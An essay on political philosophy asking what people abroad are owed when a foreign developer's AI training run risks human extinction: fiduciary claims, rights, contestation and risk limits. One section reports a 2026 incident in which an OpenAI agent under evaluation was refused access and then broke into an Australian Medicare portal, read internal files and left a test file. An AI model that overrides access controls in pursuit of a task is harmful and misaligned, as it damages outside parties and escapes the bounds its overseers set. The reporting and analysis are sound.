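A fiduciary's claim can go further than a representative's, because a fiduciary may decide things for other people. A guardian who lawfully sells her ward's house gives him no orders, but she exercises authority over him because the sale changes what he owns. This complicates Beckman's view that people are subject only to those who claim to direct their conduct.

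F would be claiming this sort of authority if its board purported to accept the 1% risk on humanity's behalf. Parents do something similar when they consent to a child's operation, and the child then can't complain that the surgeon had no permission. If F's consent counted in the same way, the people of B could no longer complain that F gambled with their lives without asking.

F's approval of the run changes the chances that people in B will survive, but it leaves their rights exactly as they were. Merely claiming to consent for them wouldn't make them F's subjects either. If it did, anyone could rule the world by claiming to consent for everybody. But suppose A's courts began to dismiss foreigners' lawsuits on the grounds that F, as humanity's fiduciary, had already accepted the risk for them. F's claim would then have legal effects on people in B, and they would have a good case for calling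 themselves subjects of both F and A's courts.

Without such recognition, a claim to serve people can't by itself make them subjects. Suppose F deletes its mission statement, and a rival, G, runs an equally dangerous system purely for profit. The farmer's position with respect to F hasn't changed, and her position with respect to G is no better. It would be very strange if F had ruled her until it deleted the statement, while G had never ruled her at all.

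### Answering without ruling

F's promise might still give the farmer a right to some answers, even though a promise normally needs someone to accept it and she never did. Suppose a man collects money at a village fair for the children of a distant orphanage, who know nothing about it. He surely owes the children, as well as the villagers, an account of what he did with the money. He raised it in the children's name, so he owes them this even though they never accepted his offer.

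Developers also gain from acting in humanity's name, because it helps them recruit idealistic staff and may make officials more willing to trust them. How much they gain is uncertain, and harder to measure than donations to a charity. Still, a company that uses the farmer's welfare to win people's trust can't reasonably tell her that what it does is none of her business.

The law already attaches duties to this sort of self-appointment. English courts call someone who takes over the management of a trust without any right to do so a trustee *de son tort* ("by his own wrong"). They hold him to a trustee's duties, and he can't escape them by saying that nobody appointed him. The comparison with F is imperfect because F holds none of the farmer's property, but it shows that one can acquire duties to people by presuming to act for them, without acquiring authority over them.

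Some legal theorists would say that F could have duties to humanity even if it had never presumed to act for it. Evan Fox-Decent argues in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) that the state is a fiduciary of its people because it holds discretionary power over interests they can't secure for themselves, and that this doesn't depend on their consent. One could extend the argument to a developer with power over whether everyone lives. This avoids rewarding a company for promising nothing, since G would have the same duties as F, but it also makes the mission statement almost irrelevant. Fox-Decent is also explaining how a state can have legal authority over people, and a critic of F shouldn't want F to have that authority.

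A fiduciary duty wouldn't give humanity a vote in any case. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can demand information, object when the trustee profits at their expense, and ask a court to remove him, but they don't usually vote on his investments. If F took its supposed duty to humanity seriously, it would have to disclose what it knows about the risk and include people who don't profit from the training run in judging its safety. It would also have to accept an independent body that outsiders could ask to stop it. OpenAI has gone part of the way with its public reports and safety committee. Altman writes that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", but scrutiny is a weak form of accountability when the people doing it can't impose consequences.

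### Charities help people without asking them to vote

Oxfam works for poor people all over the world, but hardly anyone thinks they should all elect its directors. If helping people entitled them to a vote, a charity would have less right to run itself the more people it tried to help. The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. A patient cured through one of its grants has reason to be glad, but that doesn't entitle them to vote for its board.

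This reply succeeds against the view that good intentions create a democratic claim, but it doesn't show that F may treat the people of B as a charity treats its beneficiaries. The farmer can't refuse F's risk the way a family can usually refuse a bed net. When a charity fails, the people it hoped to help are mostly no worse off than before, whereas F's failure would kill the people of B. F, like OpenAI Group, can also pay out its profits to investors, which a charity can't do.

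Charities do sometimes hurt people. Rubenstein argued in a 2014 article that organisations like Oxfam should be judged on whether they misuse their power, not on whether they were elected. This seems right about F too. But the farmer's complaint is then about the danger rather than F's claim to serve humanity, and the farmer could make the same complaint if F had never promised anything.

Something close to this happened in Haiti in 2010, when UN peacekeepers who were there to help brought cholera into the country through sewage from their base that got into a river. About 10,000 people died. Victims sued in New York, but American courts held that the UN was immune, and the UN did not apologise until 2016. The victims had wanted compensation, clean water and an admission of responsibility, and the opening words of the UN's charter, "We the peoples", probably mattered little to them. Extinction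 would leave nobody to compensate, so F could answer to the people of B only in advance, by showing its evidence to someone with the power to stop the run.

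## Are people exposed to foreign risk owed protection or a say?

Perhaps the people of state B have strong claims against state A, but no claim to take part in its decisions. Haiti's cholera victims, similarly, didn't ask to elect the people who run UN peacekeeping. Everyone has a right not to be put in serious danger without good reason. A respects that right if it makes sure F's system is safe, stops the training run when it can't, and compensates anyone who gets hurt. If A did all this, it is hard to see what the people of B would still be missing. A vote might help them get safety, but a majority might also approve a run that kills everyone.

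Someone can accept this objection and still take the danger seriously. A may even owe people more than a worldwide vote would require, because a right protects those who lose the vote. If 60% of the world's population accepted a 1% risk of extinction, the other 40% could still complain that nobody is entitled to gamble with their lives.

### Rights against harm instead of a place in the demos

Ben Saunders, who would let groups run their own affairs as long as they don't injure outsiders, takes a similar view of borders. He argues that the requirements of democracy give little practical guidance until we also consider other values, such as rights. He also denies that being subject to coercion entitles anyone to democratic justification. A householder who locks her door and would call the police on an intruder is relying on force, but strangers don't get a vote on the lock, because the house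 is hers. If she electrified a fence beside a public path, passers-by would have a serious complaint, and she could meet it by switching off the current. If Saunders is right, Abizadeh and Miller's dispute about whether border controls coerce people matters less than it seemed.

The example works because we already know whose house it is. Nobody has a similar prior right to decide how much danger the whole world should live with. Saunders could reply that A therefore has no right to impose any danger on B. But a ban on all danger would rule out every airline flight over a foreign country, so he needs some way to decide how much danger is too much.

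According to Sarah Song (2012), Miller suggests in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that people whom a foreign government may coerce could send representatives to speak to its legislature before it decides. The legislature would have to listen to them but would still make the decision.

Song argues that democracy itself gives us reasons to keep the demos within a state's borders. Democracy, she says, requires political equality, which means real opportunities to influence decisions as well as equal formal rights. People without money, information or spare time have fewer such opportunities. States can reduce these inequalities, but only if better-off citizens care enough about the others to pay for it. Citizens also have to concede in some disputes and trust that others will do the same later. Song thinks this solidarity is far more likely to develop within a state than across the world.

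Song has two main objections to the all-affected principle and to the principle that everyone a state coerces should have a say. The first is that each person has less voice and less motivation as the demos grows. The second is that the demos would be unstable. Each decision affects or coerces different people, so each would need its own demos. Voters would never get to know one another, representatives wouldn't know whom they answered to, and much of politics would consist of arguing about who may take part. A world state would avoid the constant changes, but she fears it would become a despotism, or at best leave people with even less influence than they have now.

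The evidence on how a country's size affects democracy is mixed. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but one statistical study that Song discusses found that larger countries score somewhat better on a standard index of democracy. Song gives this finding little weight because the index counts Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote.

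The objection about stability is much weaker for extinction than for most policies. A system that could kill everyone endangers the same people whoever trains it, so the demos for such decisions would hardly change. The objection about size remains, since this demos would have 8.2 billion members, or fewer if only adults counted. But that is an objection to a worldwide electorate, and outsiders could have some control over A without one. Song herself would let the two principles supplement territorial boundaries, for instance as grounds for giving resident foreigners the vote.

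She also criticizes Miller's proposed hearing. If coercion entitles people to democratic justification, she thinks, a state can't offer foreigners whatever voice it finds convenient. They should at least have an equal say over what kind of participation they get. Miller can answer that he never accepted the principle in that form.

### Justifying a decision to people nobody asked

Suppose A publishes a careful report on the benefits and dangers of F's training run. In it, A gives the interests of people in B the same weight as those of its own citizens and concludes that any reasonable person could accept the run. People in B can read the report, but nothing they say in reply can change the decision.

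Abizadeh would call this *hypothetical justification*, which depends on whether a decision takes proper account of everyone, not on who took part in making it. He associates it with liberalism. Democrats, in his account, demand *actual justification*, in which people take part in the political process on terms that treat them as free and equal. An enlightened autocrat could issue perfectly just laws that pass the liberal test, but they would still lack democratic legitimacy.

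According to Abizadeh, participation might matter because people need it to protect their autonomy, or because they can be autonomous under coercive laws only if they can see themselves as having authored those laws. The protection objection can accommodate the first, instrumental reason. If giving outsiders a say makes them safer, A should give them one for that reason, and if relying on experts would make them safer, A should do that instead. The second reason is harder to accommodate, because even complete safety would not give outsiders authorship of A's decisions.

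However, Abizadeh demands actual justification for coercion, and the permit for F's run doesn't coerce anyone in B. A defender of A can accept everything he says about autocrats and still hold that citizens are owed a part in making the laws they live under, while foreigners whom A merely endangers are owed a decision that takes proper account of their interests. So the distinction explains what subjects can demand, but it can't show that the people of B are subjects.

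Republicans object that A can still withdraw its protection. They don't need to show that A coerces anyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm compare people who impose risks without any checks to a doorkeeper who decides what others can safely do, while the people exposed often can't "avoid, resist, or contest" the risk.

A could answer this by writing its safety rules into a treaty enforced by an international court, so that a new government couldn't quietly relax them. The people of B would then have secure protection without having voted on anything. I think republicans should regard this as a large improvement, but A would still have made the original choice of rules.

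### A limit of one in a million

Suppose A decides by itself that no training run may carry more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. F complies, and A enforces the limit honestly for decades. Many people in B would be delighted, and this is about the best case for protection without a say.

Even here, A has made choices that the number doesn't show, such as whether the limit applies to each run or to all of them together, and what to do about mistakes in the safety assessment. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when experts calculate a tiny risk, the chance that their argument is flawed may matter more than the figure they reach. The table shows how much difference this could make if runs are independent and 8.2 billion people are alive.

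| How A applies its limit | Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run, and the assessment is right | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 1,000 runs in a year, all assessed correctly | 0.1% | 8.2 million |
| 1,000 runs a year for 50 years, all assessed correctly | 4.9% | 400 million |
| One run, with a 1% chance that the true risk is 1% | about 1 in 9,900 | 828,000 |

In the last case, nearly all the danger comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the official limit to one in a billion would barely help, but a second, independent assessment might. Even if A never broke its own rule, a thousand runs a year would produce the 0.1% risk that Altman told the Security Council was unacceptable.

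People could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the limit is strict enough. British safety regulators treat a one-in-a-million annual chance of death as broadly acceptable for an individual, and normally regard more than one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. Both thresholds apply to each person's own risk, regardless of how many people would die together. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants set stricter limits for accidents that kill more people. An accident that kills ten people may have an annual chance of up to one in 100,000, while one that kills a hundred must be a hundred times less likely. Extending that rule to 8.2 billion deaths would give an annual limit of about one in 67 sextillion (a sextillion is 1 followed by 21 zeros).

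Dutch officials didn't design the rule for extinction, and nobody could show that an AI system met it. But the difference between the British and Dutch approaches reflects different views about whether a hundred people dying together is worse than a hundred dying separately, rather than an arithmetic mistake. A parent in B whose child needs a medicine that F's system might discover could reasonably accept a risk far higher than one in a million, while someone who cares most about future generations could reasonably accept only a much lower one.

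This is a real difficulty for the protection objection, which says that people are owed safety from unacceptable risks, because somebody has to decide which risks are unacceptable. If A decides alone, A also decides how much protection the people of B are entitled to. Hypothetical justification doesn't settle where the limit should be, because reasonable people could accept or reject any of several limits.

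Still, it doesn't follow that every tiny risk to the world entitles everyone to a say. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in Hawaii and lost. CERN's physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Sun. Peruvians had no vote on the collider, and hardly anyone thinks they were entitled to one. CERN's publishing evidence that outside physicists could check seems to have been enough.

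Frontier AI has no natural record, like that of the cosmic rays, to show what happens when somebody trains such a system, and experts who read the same evidence disagree enormously. The people of B would have much less to complain about under A's one-in-a-million limit if F could prove that it met the limit as convincingly as CERN did. As things stand, they would be relying on A's judgement about a question that has no agreed answer.

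Compensation doesn't solve the problem either, because A would have to pay it before an extinction. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk would be $10 per person, or about $79 billion for all 7.86 billion outsiders, which the largest technology companies could afford. Compensation for a 1% risk would be $100,000 per person, or $786 trillion, more than six times what the world produces in a year. Requiring payment in advance would therefore at least stop the most dangerous runs.

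But regulators derive such values from small risks to separate people, and the values are probably meaningless when everyone might die together. They also depend on income, so A might offer a farmer in B less than a dollar. She couldn't refuse even if she thought that was too little, as if a neighbour had demolished her house and then paid her what he considered a fair price.

### Contestation

A hearing before A's legislature might give outsiders too little influence, and a worldwide vote might give them too much. Contestation is an intermediate option that lets people force a review of a decision without voting on it.

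Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, argues that democracy should give people ways to contest decisions as well as elections. He notes that few people would happily call a regime democratic if it had impeccable elections but no viable opposition or independent courts. Elsewhere he compares voters to authors and people who contest decisions to editors, who don't write the text but can send it back.

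In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that effective contestation requires decision-makers to give reasons that people can examine, a way for people to raise objections, and a forum that hears those objections properly and responds to them. By this standard, outsiders exposed to a risk need information about the danger, a forum they can reach, and the power to force a review even if the decision-maker doesn't want one.

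The gas field under the Dutch province of Groningen shows why the last of these matters. Maheshwari and Nyholm mention the lawsuits there as a case of companies imposing grave risks on residents without their agreement. Extraction caused earthquakes that damaged thousands of homes. After a strong one in 2012, the mining regulator advised reducing production as quickly as possible, but production went up in 2013. The residents could vote, but they made up only about 3% of the Dutch population, and the rest of the country heated its homes with the gas. In 2017 a court annulled the government's extraction plan because the minister hadn't justified it adequately, and told him to decide again. The next year the government announced that it would end extraction altogether. Political pressure and another earthquake contributed to that decision, but the court had forced the government to answer to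 residents who could be outvoted.

Suppose the people of B could contest A's one-in-a-million limit. Their experts would get F's safety assessment and notice that the limit applies separately to each run and ignores the chance of error. They would take these objections to a panel that A doesn't control, which would send the decision back to A. A might then tighten the limit, show that the objections were mistaken, or keep the limit and give better reasons for it. The panel would also need the power to suspend the run in the meantime, because it couldn't remedy an extinction afterwards.

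Song's arguments don't count much against such a panel, which needs no worldwide electorate and no solidarity among billions of strangers. The boundary problem remains, because somebody has to choose the panel's members and decide who may bring a case, but it seems less serious here. Hearing an objection from someone who was never in danger wastes some of the panel's time, whereas an ineligible voter might change the result of an election.

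Suspending a run can be harmful, however. Suppose F's system would prevent ten million deaths from disease a year. A six-month suspension would then lead to five million deaths. If the run had a 1% chance of killing everyone, that number would be small compared with the 82 million expected deaths from the run. But if the chance were one in a million, it would be about 600 times the 8,200 expected deaths. A rival state could also bring weak objections just to slow A down. A panel would therefore need strict deadlines, and it should probably dismiss most challenges to runs whose risk is very small and well understood.

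James Bohman, a political philosopher who applied republican ideas to international politics, argued in *Democracy across Borders* (2007) that people also need the power to start a discussion. He thought that people who can only respond to what others put on the agenda lack the minimum that democracy requires. He wanted many overlapping publics (*demoi*) to have this power, rather than a single global electorate. The people of B might win every challenge to the details of A's limit yet never get anyone to discuss whether companies should build such systems at all. Bohman would let them raise that question before A issued a permit.

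Someone who thinks outsiders are owed only protection could accept all of this as a way of catching mistakes. They would then disagree with a republican only if contestation stopped improving safety. Suppose A's regulators became so good that no outside challenge ever revealed an error. On the protection view, A could abolish the panel and save the money. The republican would keep it, because without it the people of B would again depend on A's regulators staying that good.

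### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. The case endangered no one's life, but it is a good test of how far outsiders can contest what a foreign developer does. Australians who had never used OpenAI's products had no more dealings with this agent than the people of B have with F.

The agent was taking part in an internal evaluation and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got the portal's server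 to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it access, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past activity. The company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and 29 days after that record. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI sent the notice by email to an address for security tips from the public. Information Age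 reports that staff found it there about a day and a half later, and that the prime minister's office heard about it only after nine days.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that within a week OpenAI had apologised and promised to set up an Australian task force.

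In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response hadn't been good enough. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he described a new system that monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said the system had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. An Anthropic representative told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, which nobody on the committee could easily check.

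On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The recommendation on incident reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no starting date. Some coverage overstated it, including CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, which reported that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government also plans separate legislation, with a new regulator that could test models independently and penalise companies.

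Reports also differ on whether OpenAI broke the law. Head Topics reports that it didn't, and that federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Arab48, an Arabic news site that draws on the Associated Press, describes the question as unresolved. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, so the doubt may be about whether anyone at OpenAI intended to commit it.

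Australians therefore got some of what contestation requires, but mostly because OpenAI cooperated. They learned of the breach because the company told them. At the time, developers could choose whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, though OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law on reporting. The committee gave Australians a forum, and OpenAI had good reasons to appear, since it wants to do business in a rich country that is about to regulate it. A developer with no Australian customers might have declined the invitation.

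Australians had no power to force a review of OpenAI's decisions. The rapid review looked at how the Australian government handles AI incidents, not whether OpenAI should let poorly safeguarded agents operate on the internet. OpenAI tightened its monitoring, but nobody in Australia could have ordered it to. Australians had considerably more power over their own government. When Senator Fatima Payman asked for documents about the breach, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The committee had no comparable way to obtain OpenAI's internal records from California.

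The planned law could narrow this gap by requiring independent tests and prompt reports from developers who want to sell in Australia. Tuvalu could pass the same law, but a developer could just stop selling to its 10,000 people. The Australian remedies also all came after the event. That was tolerable when an agent had read some file names and health statistics, but it would not be tolerable with F's system.

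### What international forums offer

Outsiders without a large market depend more on international bodies, which so far offer information and discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. B's government can therefore raise F's training run with A's government at the Dialogue. But the panel can't demand F's safety assessment, and the Dialogue can't suspend the run or make A reconsider it.

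In September 2026 Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the United States and China, Axios reported. Nearly all frontier developers are in these two countries, so if the arrangement helps them avoid a disaster, it could make the people of B considerably safer. But B's government has no part in it and would learn about an incident only if one of the two governments chose to tell it.
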